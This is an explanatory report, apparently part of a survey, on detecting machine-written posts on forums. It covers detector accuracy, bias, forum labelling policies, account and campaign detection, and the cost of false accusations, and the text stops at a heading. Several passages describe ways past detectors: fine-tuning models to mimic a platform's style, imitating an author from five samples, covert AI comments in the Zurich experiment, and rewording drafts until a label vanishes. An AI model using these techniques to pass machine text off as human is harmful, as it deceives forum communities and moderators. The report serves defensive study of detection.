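If 500 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, a detector with false positive and false negative rates of 0.5%, roughly Pangram's results on Amazon reviews, would flag about 497 machine-written posts and 48 human ones. About 9% of those 545 flags would be wrong. GPTZero's worst results on the same reviews were a false positive rate of 2.38% and a false negative rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag 475 machine-written posts and 226 human ones, so 32% of its 701 flags would be wrong. It would wrongly flag almost five times as many human posts as the first detector, with a false positive rate about two percentage points higher.

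Machine-written posts were much rarer than that on r/ChangeMyView during the Zurich experiment. With both error rates at 0.5%, a detector would have flagged all 14 of the researchers' comments on a typical day and 35 human-written posts, so 71% of the flags would have been wrong. An ordinary reader would have done far worse. A moderator could check the 49 flagged posts by hand, for instance by looking at each account's history.

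Someone who writes 200 comments, each with a 0.5% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of getting at least one if the errors are independent. If a detector instead reacts to a writer's style, a few members will be falsely flagged repeatedly while most never are.

Testing a text in pieces raises the risk in the same way. Last July the essayist deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, described an accuser who had run a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays through Pangram. The detector labeled the passage entirely AI-written. When deBoer entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it entirely human, and it reported high confidence both times. When he cut the passage into smaller pieces, it labeled those human too. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 passages of 300 words. If each has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, someone who tests them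 all has about an 8% chance of finding at least one false flag to use against an innocent writer.

### Tests on newer models

Jabarian and Imas expected their results to become outdated quickly and recommended regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks. The four models they used are now old.

Plain output from newer models is no harder to catch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a check in which Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a larger test with the June 2026 versions of the detectors. It used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages on similar subjects. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages and between them missed two of the 297 machine-written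 ones. Originality.ai missed one machine-written passage but wrongly flagged 19 human ones, 16 of them fiction.

Epoch AI then showed each model five real passages by an author and asked it to write a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect. On imitated blog posts, the genre closest to forum posts, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. Anyone can paste five posts into a chatbot, so these rates are probably a better estimate of how often detectors miss deliberate deception than the rates for plain prompts. Fine-tuning a model on a community's posts takes more work but makes the text harder to detect.

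A detector can also fail when a new model comes out, and its users may not notice. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts that predated ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85% of the rewrites by its next model. But they caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of their predecessors.

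The researchers then tried to cover all 23 models. Running 23 detectors side by side caught nearly everything, but it flagged 12% of human abstracts because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all the models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram, tested separately, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The machine abstracts were rewrites of human text, which are harder to catch than text a model writes from scratch. Still, a forum that relied on such a detector would have seen little sign of the posts it missed, because complaints would come from people it had wrongly accused.

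The largest recent test also suggests that forums may not need a specialised product. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general chat models a document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, also caught 97% and flagged no human texts. The documents averaged 751 words and were mostly essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing, so the result does not carry over to comments of two or three sentences.

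The models did less well on texts with human ideas and AI wording, including human drafts that a model had polished. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled 81% of the group correctly. Some of the edits changed only about 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such texts should count as AI writing. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing exceeds a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group.

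A moderator who pastes a comment into a chat model to check for AI could learn who wrote it, which is a risk for people who post under a pseudonym. Desai and colleagues also asked Fable 5.2 to name who wrote the human texts. Without searching the web, it gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that several popular detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English speakers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, summarise the usual explanation. Many early detectors looked for low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict the next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people who have a smaller range of words and phrases in a second language.

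Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its product showed a significant difference only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. That may reassure a university that marks long essays, but most forum comments are shorter than 300 words.

Detectors have changed since then. Pangram does not use perplexity, according to Epoch AI. GPTZero still uses it, and misclassified none of the 495 human passages. But those passages came from established authors, so the result is little evidence of how GPTZero handles writing by people still learning English.

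A later test examined Timi Olagunju's argument in the Pan African Review that detectors are biased against African writers because those writers learn to write careful, grammatical English. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports the test, which the blogger Cremieux ran. If Olagunju were right, Pangram should also flag articles that the magazine published before chatbots were common. It flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024, and then a growing share from 2024 onwards. This is good evidence against a large bias in Pangram, though a true rate of up to about 2% could still produce no flags in 150 articles. Pangram's training data might also have included the old articles as examples of human writing. Edited magazine articles also differ a good deal from comments typed in a hurry, so the result may not apply to those.

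Chambers and Kelley tested a similar complaint from autistic writers, some of whom report that teachers and colleagues mistake their prose for a chatbot's. They compared posts from 13 Reddit communities for autistic people with posts from 12 general ones, about 60,000 in all. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words, and the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism communities.

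The study used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which dates from 2019 and should not be relied on by any forum today. It found a difference in that one program, but it can't show whether current detectors have it. The researchers also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted, which would tend to hide part of any real difference. Some posts dated from after ChatGPT's launch and may have been machine-written.

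The study is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago audit. Jabarian and Imas appear to have used the same detector, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of their human texts, compared with fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. Differences in the kind of text can hardly explain so large a gap. One of the teams may have mistaken the probability that a text is human for the probability that it is AI. That mistake would not affect the audit's results for the commercial detectors.

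Accurate detectors can still affect some groups more than others. People who write in a second language have more reason to use a model for translation or grammar, so a forum that labels AI wording will label their posts more often, even if every label is correct. Whether that is fair depends on the label's purpose.

### Automatic labels on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, runs an AI-text detector on its members' posts. On 7 May 2026 it began requiring authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, described the rule as a compromise between banning AI writing and relying on readers' votes. They rejected a ban because some writers find models helpful and some readers don't mind. Votes alone seemed too weak to them because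 many machine-written posts look worth reading, and readers spend time on them before finding only a few bullet points' worth of ideas.

Disclosure failed in both directions within two months. Members who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. Others put little effort into posts that a model had written, then added a notice claiming that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. The rule rewarded these false notices. Tremlett confirmed in the comments that he had meant the notice to make AI drafting slightly more burdensome, but the burden fell on the people who told the truth.

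On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement and began scanning every post with Pangram. Moderators had already been using it privately to decide whether a post needed a disclosure, and had found it "remarkably accurate". Posts are now labelled "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or get no label. Tremlett and Francis chose broad bands to avoid relying on Pangram's exact score, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. They have not published the cutoff scores.

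The forum does not label comments or "quick takes", its short informal posts, although it asks people to disclose AI writing there. The audit found that detectors make most of their mistakes on short texts, which is a good reason to leave them out. On a busier site, cost would be another reason. Desai and colleagues put Pangram's standard price at $0.05 per 100 words, so scanning 7,000 comments of 80 words each, about the daily traffic of r/ChangeMyView, would cost $280 a day. That is a lot for a forum run by volunteers.

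Pangram also scans saved drafts, so authors can see their label before they publish. This spares honest writers a surprise, but it also lets dishonest ones reword a post until the label disappears. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation, and a person then decides. It isn't clear what evidence besides old drafts would settle such a dispute.

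"Partly AI-written" is probably the least reliable of the labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero when only "AI" verdicts count, and much higher rates when "mixed" verdicts also count. However, neither detector gave a mixed verdict on any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. The forum leaves lightly edited posts unlabelled, which should help by keeping the doubtful cases out.

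Members disagreed about whether the labels measure the right thing. Brad West pointed out that someone who copies a model's mistaken reasoning into their own words gets no label, while someone who checks every claim and reworks the wording with a model gets one. Nick Laing replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't see whose words they are reading, and that he wanted to know when he was talking to a person. Labels help with Laing's concern but are little help in judging whether anyone stands behind the content, which was West's concern.

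The forum has not published how many posts it has labelled, how many authors have objected or how often those objections were correct. The moderators base their confidence in Pangram on their own experience, but they would not notice machine-written posts that it misses.

LessWrong, which also uses Pangram to enforce its policy on AI text, has better figures. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) looked for a false positive among passages of 100 to 1,000 words from before 2020, picking ones that seemed likely to trigger the detector. Pangram flagged none of the 1,226. Unless it was trained on those posts, its actual false positive rate on writing like this is probably below 0.3%.

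Ruby also ran Pangram on 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. In 2024 it flagged 16% of the new users' posts and 3% of the established users'. In 2026 it flagged 74% and 6%. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, fewer than 1% of the 2026 flags on new users would be wrong, compared with about 5% of those on established users. A flag is therefore weaker evidence against an established user than against a new one.

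## Short posts from fine-tuned models and the limits of detection

Detectors catch almost all machine-written text when a passage is several hundred words long and in a chatbot's default style. But many forum comments are two or three casual sentences, and an operator can fine-tune a model to write like the members of a particular site.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) tests this case. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, of Canada's National Research Council, gathered 11,000 tweets that people had written before March 2022, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics such as abortion, Brexit and climate change. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open Llama models produce 505,159 posts on the same topics. The models wrote some posts by rewording a human tweet and others from only a short description of a tweet's subject and stance, which is closer to how an astroturfing campaign would work.

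The researchers also fine-tuned each model on unrelated tweets from 2019 so that it picked up the platform's style. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took at most about three hours.

### Known models and private ones

The researchers tested detection under two assumptions. In the ideal case, the defender has posts from the very model that the operator uses and trains a classifier on them. In the realistic case, the operator keeps the model private and the defender relies on existing tools such as GPTZero. Each test used equal numbers of human and machine-written posts, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows how often each method was right about posts that the models wrote from a description:

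| Model | Trained classifier, ordinary model | Trained classifier, fine-tuned model | GPTZero, ordinary model | GPTZero, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

GPTZero did no better than chance on posts from fine-tuned models. None of the other three off-the-shelf detectors exceeded 61% accuracy on any fine-tuned model. GPTZero also did worse when an ordinary model had reworded a human tweet, with accuracy between 62% and 85%.

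Even in the ideal case, the classifier would be of little use to a moderator. Its accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 71.6%. If it misclassified human and machine-written posts at the same rate, 28.4%, then in a forum where 500 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, it would flag 358 of those and about 2,700 human posts, so 88% of its flags would be wrong.

Dawkins and colleagues then gave the defender slightly less information. They made two fine-tuned versions of each model, differing only in the number of training tweets, and trained a classifier on text from one version to detect text from the other. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 78.2%. Classifiers trained only on text from ordinary, untuned models scored between 50% and 56% on text from fine-tuned ones. Other detectors estimate how predictable a text is to a particular model. For these, a closely related fine-tuned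 model was about as poor a stand-in as the untuned original, so a defender who correctly guesses the operator's model family gains little.

People found the fine-tuned posts harder to recognise too. In an online study, 250 participants judged correctly 61.2% of the time when the machine-written tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% of the time when the tweets came from the fine-tuned version.

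The study covers English posts on one platform, and the models date from 2024. It did not test Pangram, the strongest detector in the Chicago audit. Dawkins and colleagues expect detection to work better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit.

### Why short, informal posts are hard

Many detectors add up small pieces of evidence word by word. Suppose a detector gives each word a score that averages 0 in human text and 0.2 in machine text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and flags any text whose average score is above 0.1. If the scores are independent, the average varies less in longer texts, and at 400 words the detector misclassifies only 2% of human texts and 2% of machine texts. Each error rate rises to 16% at 100 words and 31% at 25 words, the length of a typical short comment.

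Words in real text depend on their neighbours, so a detector needs more text than it would if words were independent. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) derives a minimum length for this kind of detector, corrected for that dependence. It also shows why a threshold that works on essays can fail on comments. The scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter, so more of them cross a fixed threshold unless their average also shifts. The paper proposes withholding a verdict at lengths where the detector would miss too much machine text.

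In experiments for *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector also got worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50, and even the best did poorly at the shortest lengths. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) offers another reason for the decline. Machine-written text contains stretches that look human, and although a long text usually has other stretches that reveal its origin, a short post may not.

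Informal style causes a separate problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that many detectors rely on stylistic cues peculiar to their training texts, which may not work on other texts. The tweets in *When Detection Fails* show how easily fine-tuning can remove such cues. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used far more emojis than people did, wrote longer tweets and rarely mentioned other users. On a scale where 1 would mean that every machine post had more emojis than every human one, the difference was 0.92 before fine-tuning and 0.05 after. The difference in length fell from 0.60 to 0.08.

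Milder imitation has a smaller effect on detection. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), three detectors caught an average of 80% of machine-written texts not tailored to an audience and 72% of those tailored well to a particular group.

### A ceiling on every detector

These failures could be faults of today's detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked how well any possible detector could do.

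Their answer depends on total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart two sources of text are. Take any rule that flags some texts and passes others. It flags a certain share of the machine texts and a certain share of the human ones. TV is the largest gap between those two shares that any rule could produce:

TV = max over all sets of texts *E* of | P(machine text is in *E*) − P(human text is in *E*) |.

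TV is 0 if the two sources produce the same texts equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text. It is also the highest value any detector could reach on Youden's J, the statistic the Chicago audit used to choose thresholds.

It follows that a detector which flags a share *x* of human texts can catch at most *x* + TV of the machine ones. Averaging this limit over every *x* from 0 to 1, and remembering that nothing can catch more than 100%, gives a limit on AUROC. This is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The limit is

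AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV between the two sources | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts any detector can catch while flagging 1% of human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.875, the detector would miss about half of the machine-written texts if a forum allowed it to flag only 1% of human-written ones.

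The formula can also be used in reverse, to find a minimum TV from a detector's accuracy. An accuracy of 71.6% on equal numbers of human and machine posts means a gap of about 0.43 between the shares of machine and human posts that the detector flagged, so the TV between the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets and the human ones was at least about 0.43. GPTZero therefore missed a measurable difference. A better detector could pick up more of the difference, but the theorem can't be used to calculate how much more, because nobody knows the true TV.

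### Why long, ordinary text is still easy to catch

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would become harder over time, assuming that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. They tested this assumption on a toy language, where they could calculate TV exactly, and on four sizes of GPT-2, where they could only estimate TV from human web text. In both cases TV fell as the models got larger.

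Since then, models have improved greatly, but detectors have still caught their ordinary prose. Desai and colleagues' near-perfect results with Gemini 4 Carbon mean that the TV between their machine-written and human documents was at least about 0.97. The theorem is still correct, but it limits detectors only when TV is small.

One reason is length, because even a slight difference in a model's word choice adds up over several hundred words. The other is that AI companies train chat models to be helpful assistants, not to write like a random member of the public. Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's model had written a text, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading models evidently still have recognisable styles of their own.

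A more capable model can probably imitate people better when trained to, but its default style won't necessarily become more human. The tweets from fine-tuned models were short and written to imitate people, and a forum has to expect some posts like these alongside the many that people paste straight from a chatbot.

### More posts from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the theorem's bound but argued that it is too pessimistic in practice, because a defender often has more than one text. A Twitter account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. (This is a different team from the one that ran the Thanksgiving study.)

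If the posts are independent and the two sources differ at all, the TV between *n* posts from one source and *n* posts from the other rises towards 1 as *n* grows, so enough posts will tell the sources apart. The TV is roughly 1 − e^(−*nC*), where *C* measures how much the sources differ per post. The number of posts a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single posts, so if that distance halves, the detector needs about four times as many.

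For example, suppose that a detector's scores for human and machine comments follow bell curves of equal width, and that the TV for a single comment is only 0.1. Averaging the scores over an account's comments would give the following results:

| Comments per account | TV | Machine-run accounts caught while flagging 1% of human ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 57% |
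| 400 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

It is practically impossible to tell whether a machine wrote a single comment of this kind, but it becomes possible with an account's whole history. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, and reported that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two. Under the bell-curve assumption, a second passage should raise 73% to only about 81%, so the way they built the pairs probably contributed to the jump. Their other experiments, in which detection improved steadily as texts got longer, support the theory better.

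The theory depends on several assumptions that forums often break, the first being that the texts are independent. One account's comments tend to share subjects and phrases, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 unrelated comments would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent texts and showed that detection remains possible but requires more texts.

Fairness is a harder problem because no forum member writes like the average of all humans. If someone's natural style scores like a machine's, a longer posting history makes the detector more confident in the false accusation instead of correcting it. Even the 1% false positive rate in the table would mean 200 wrongly flagged members on a forum with 20,000 active human accounts.

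The calculation also assumes that one source wrote all the posts. If someone writes most of their own comments and occasionally pastes in a chatbot's answer, averaging over their history will hide the machine-written ones.

Averaging over an account's history doesn't work on new accounts, which have none. Machine text is most common in new accounts, at least on LessWrong, and an operator can abandon an account and open another. The accounts in the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView posted about 46 comments each, going by the released archive. With the numbers assumed above, a detector that flagged 1% of human accounts would have caught only about a quarter of machine accounts with even that many comments.

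Moderators who recheck an account after every post give the detector more chances to make a false accusation. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a method for this problem. The program starts with an imaginary stake and, as each new text arrives, bets that its source differs from a pool of known human writing. If the source matches that pool, the program can't expect to profit, so a large win is evidence of a machine. Tests of this kind can keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the moderator looks. The method still needs human examples that resemble the member's own writing, or it will flag people who merely write unusually.

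### Judging the account instead of the words

An account also leaves evidence besides its prose. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined Twitter accounts' profile details (such as bio, creation date and number of followers), the order in which they posted, replied and reposted, and the scores that two AI-text detectors gave their tweets. Its program correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in one public collection of human and LLM-driven accounts, and 97.50% in another.

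The tweets contributed very little to the program's accuracy. Using only the profile details, the researchers got accuracies of 98.46% and 99.00%, as good as the full program or better. Using only the detectors' scores for the tweets, they got 82% and 80%. This initially seems like good news for forums, since fine-tuning a model does not change when somebody opened an account or who follows it.

However, a program could do well on these profiles by learning how each group of accounts was collected, rather than how bots differ from people. In the first collection, the human accounts came from older datasets, some dating from 2017 to 2019, and the LLM-driven accounts came from 2023. In the second, the bots came from a simulation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that standard tests of bot detection often give inflated results. It recommends comparing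 bots with people who post just as often, and testing programs on later data and on other platforms. Wang and colleagues instead split each collection at random into training and test accounts, so their figures measure how well the program classifies other accounts from the same collection.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) focuses on changes in how an account behaves. This approach suits bought or hijacked accounts, which have a long human history and would pass a check on their age. People also change their habits for innocent reasons, such as a new job or a new translation tool, so a change is a better reason to review an account than to ban it.

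### Looking for groups of accounts

Defenders can also pool evidence across accounts. A campaign needs many accounts to say similar things, so its members may resemble each other even if each one looks human. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this in *TeleTwin*, using 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the 2025 conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote all of the campaigns' text, placing fictional claims between ordinary-looking posts.

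The traditional warning signs worked only against careless campaigns. Searching for identical messages found every campaign that copied its text across channels, but did no better than chance once each channel had its own wording. Searching for shared links also did no better than chance when the campaign used none, nor did searching for simultaneous posting when the channels spread their posts over several hours.

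A program that compared the meaning of messages did much better. It separated campaign channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly when each campaign channel posted its claim four times a day, even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. Rewording a claim hides its origin from someone who reads only one message, but it doesn't change the meaning that the program compares.

Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. When each channel pushed a vague claim only once a day, the AUROC was still 0.94 for channels that reworded the claim and 0.87 for those that restated it in a distinct voice. But an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and these campaigns had only ten channels among roughly 200.

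The program also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. To catch 80% of the channels in the quietest campaign, it had to flag 17% of the ordinary ones. It flagged 30% of ordinary "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the rates are rough. The program tended to flag channels that relay the same news sources, and a forum could expect similar mistakes with members of a church or union who repeat shared talking points.

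Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote the posts of most ordinary channels. Detection by comparing meanings fell to an AUROC of about 0.6, and catching 80% of a campaign meant flagging more than half of the ordinary channels. The simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so a campaign no longer stood out. A single model wrote for all of them, which exaggerates the effect, but real forums could move in the same direction as more members use chatbots to write.

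Some simulated channels also picked up a campaign's claims and repeated them in their own posts. In runs where ordinary channels followed the campaign's channels, the program flagged 64 to 72 ordinary channels, of which 6 to 11 had done this. Comparing the meanings of posts can't distinguish a campaign's own accounts from the people it has persuaded, so a forum that acted on such flags would punish members for having been convinced.

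## Accusations of AI writing on Reddit and Hacker News

Most forum members have no detection software and judge posts by eye. When a comment sounds like a chatbot to them, some reply to say so. If a person wrote the comment, that reply does harm even though nobody posted machine-written text.

### The rise of "AI slop"

In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) studied accusations of AI writing in 25 million Hacker News and Reddit comments from 2023 to 2026. They used a language model to check a sample of 7,500, because a comment can mention ChatGPT without accusing anyone. They also sorted 300 confirmed accusations by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or protesting.

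The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" now accounts for 94% of the insults. Older words for fakery, such as "astroturf" and "shill" (someone who secretly promotes a product), did not show a similar rise, so a general increase in distrust of strangers' motives doesn't explain the change. The tone of the accusations shifted from mockery towards gatekeeping and broader protest.

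The tenfold rise is in how people word their accusations, and it doesn't show that they make ten times as many. The share would have risen just as much if members had only switched from writing "ChatGPT wrote this" to writing "AI slop". The word "slop" was spreading anyway. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) traces its online use to forums such as 4chan, where people in the 2010s applied it to lazy, formulaic films. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for very low-quality internet content, "especially" content made with AI. Someone who calls a comment slop may therefore only mean that it is bad. Gilbert's report that members of AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other is better evidence of a rise in numbers, although it covers only one forum.

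Miklian and Katsos then tested whether accusers respond to signs of AI writing by comparing comments that had drawn an accusation with matched comments that had not. Certain features of prose do statistically separate AI text from human text, but they did not predict which human comments people accused.

This result has several possible explanations. Accusers may be sincere but bad at recognising AI writing, as most people are with short comments. They may be reacting to something other than the prose, such as a new account or an odd username. Miklian and Katsos favour a third explanation, that accusations have become a way to police who sounds authentic and to show which side the accuser is on. They conclude that better detectors won't stop the accusations.

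The matched test can't distinguish between these explanations, so support for the third depends mainly on how the researchers classified the 300 accusations. If many accusers are honestly mistaken, a reliable detector might well help, at least on posts long enough for it to work. The Effective Altruism Forum could test this by comparing the number of accusations before and after it began labelling posts automatically.

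The researchers explain the spread of accusations with signalling theory, which deals with how people judge qualities they can't observe directly. Readers who can no longer treat fluent prose as a sign of effort look for other signs. If ordinary readers can't check whether a sign works, it can become popular without being accurate.

### What a false accusation costs

WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who wrote a comment to help someone and got a reply accusing her of using AI. She has since had to defend herself about a dozen times in five months, and some of the accusations turned into harassment. She was hurt that people "don't even bother reading what you wrote".

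According to Gilbert, AskHistorians members once accused a famous historian, who had taken part in the community for years, of posting AI writing. Members rarely accuse the forum's AI-powered bots, but they often accuse people with disabilities and people who are still learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. Critics have raised similar concerns about early AI detectors. Some of the people accused stop taking part, so the forum loses their answers.

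Accusations could also drive writers away in the lemons model, where a careful post takes 7 units of effort to write and brings the writer a benefit of 10 − 8*p* if readers believe that a share *p* of posts is machine-written. Suppose an accusation adds a loss of 5 in distress and time spent on a defence.

| Chance that a careful post draws an accusation | Average cost of posting | Highest *p* at which the writer keeps posting |
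|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 37.5% |
| 10% | 7.5 | 31% |
| 20% | 8 | 25% |

If accusers single out people who write in a second language, those writers leave first. Growing suspicion also lowers the reward for a careful post and makes an accusation more likely.

People who do use AI can also feel deterred. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum member who had written a post with AI help complained that readers demanded full counterarguments and criticised its tone because it "felt AI-ish". The author worried that others with something to say and only an hour to write it would decide not to post. Readers may have good reason to check AI-assisted posts more closely, but doing the same to every post that merely sounds like AI also burdens honest writers.

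### Suspicion and trust

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people thought worse of others, and trusted them less, when they believed those others were using AI. In an experiment with online marketplace profiles, people distrusted the owners of profiles they suspected an AI had written, but only when they saw AI-written profiles alongside human ones, as they would on most forums.

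*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that people who did not know AI had altered some of the posts considered those posts as trustworthy as the human-written ones. Readers therefore seem to lose trust in a post because they believe AI was involved, whether or not they are right.

This matters a lot on health forums, where people look for advice from others who have the same condition. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether people with a condition could help moderate AI advice about it. Participants read advice about diabetes or back pain and judged whether a person or an AI had written it. Neither having the condition nor training in recognising AI text helped them. Many relied on misleading cues, especially when judging diabetes advice.

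Shulman and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people correctly identified about 65% of human answers to health questions and mistook the rest for a chatbot's. One suspicious reader is enough for an accusation, and if three people independently judged a human answer at that rate, at least one would mistake it for a chatbot's about 72% of the time. Readers who aren't asked to judge who wrote an answer would presumably be suspicious less often.

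In mental health forums, a reply is valuable partly because somebody chose to write it. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong et al., 2026) presents a tool that drafts supportive replies or suggests changes to a person's own draft. In interviews, 15 people who had used it to answer real posts said that it made replying easier and that they felt more confident. Such a tool might therefore help people who would otherwise get no answer.

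But the participants also expected that if many people used AI help, readers would start to doubt replies written without it. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". They did not measure it, but students in the Thanksgiving study showed similar suspicion in threads written only by people.

### How moderators judge

A member who publicly accuses someone of using AI risks very little by being wrong. But moderators can ban people, and those interviewed by Lloyd and colleagues worried about banning the wrong person. In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 Reddit communities. They deliberately chose moderators whose communities restricted AI text.

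One moderator of a political community called accusations of AI use "a form of incivility". A moderator of r/Zelda described threads that filled up with the same argument about AI art, with some people attacking those who used AI and others attacking the critics. Yet seven of the moderators relied on ordinary members to help find machine-written posts. A forum that asks its members to look for AI will probably get more accusations.

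The moderators looked for several kinds of evidence:

- **Wording:** phrases or patterns that they associated with chatbots.
- **The account:** a post in a very different style from the same person's replies, or the habits of a spam account.
- **Local habits:** a formal tone that didn't match how regulars write.
- **Facts:** claims that an expert would find odd. On r/museum, for example, a moderator would be suspicious of a 16th-century French academic painter whom nobody had heard of.

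Only the first of these depends on the words alone, and most accusers have nothing else to judge by. Wikipedia also tells its editors that style by itself is not enough evidence for a sanction.

Six moderators also pasted posts into detectors, but none trusted the results completely. One had tried a detector that flagged every poem and did badly on anything under about 100 words. Moderators on r/changemyview always tried to talk to the member, and those on r/explainlikeimfive might watch an account for a while before banning it. These checks all add to the moderators' work.

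Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that the methods might be biased, which worried Lloyd and colleagues. Moderators get little feedback on their mistakes. They may never learn about a machine-written post they missed, and someone they wrongly banned may leave without appealing. Seven moderators said that machine-written posts had become less common after their communities adopted rules, but they could count only the posts they noticed.

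The interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's launch, when factual errors often revealed that a chatbot had written a post. Several moderators expected detection to get harder, and Gilbert's account from September 2026 suggests that it did. AskHistorians now removes all public accusations, allows some AI use and lets members appeal. Its moderators still sometimes mistake real people for bots and ban them, and Gilbert has seen members withdraw after being wrongly flagged.

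### Judgement by a crowd

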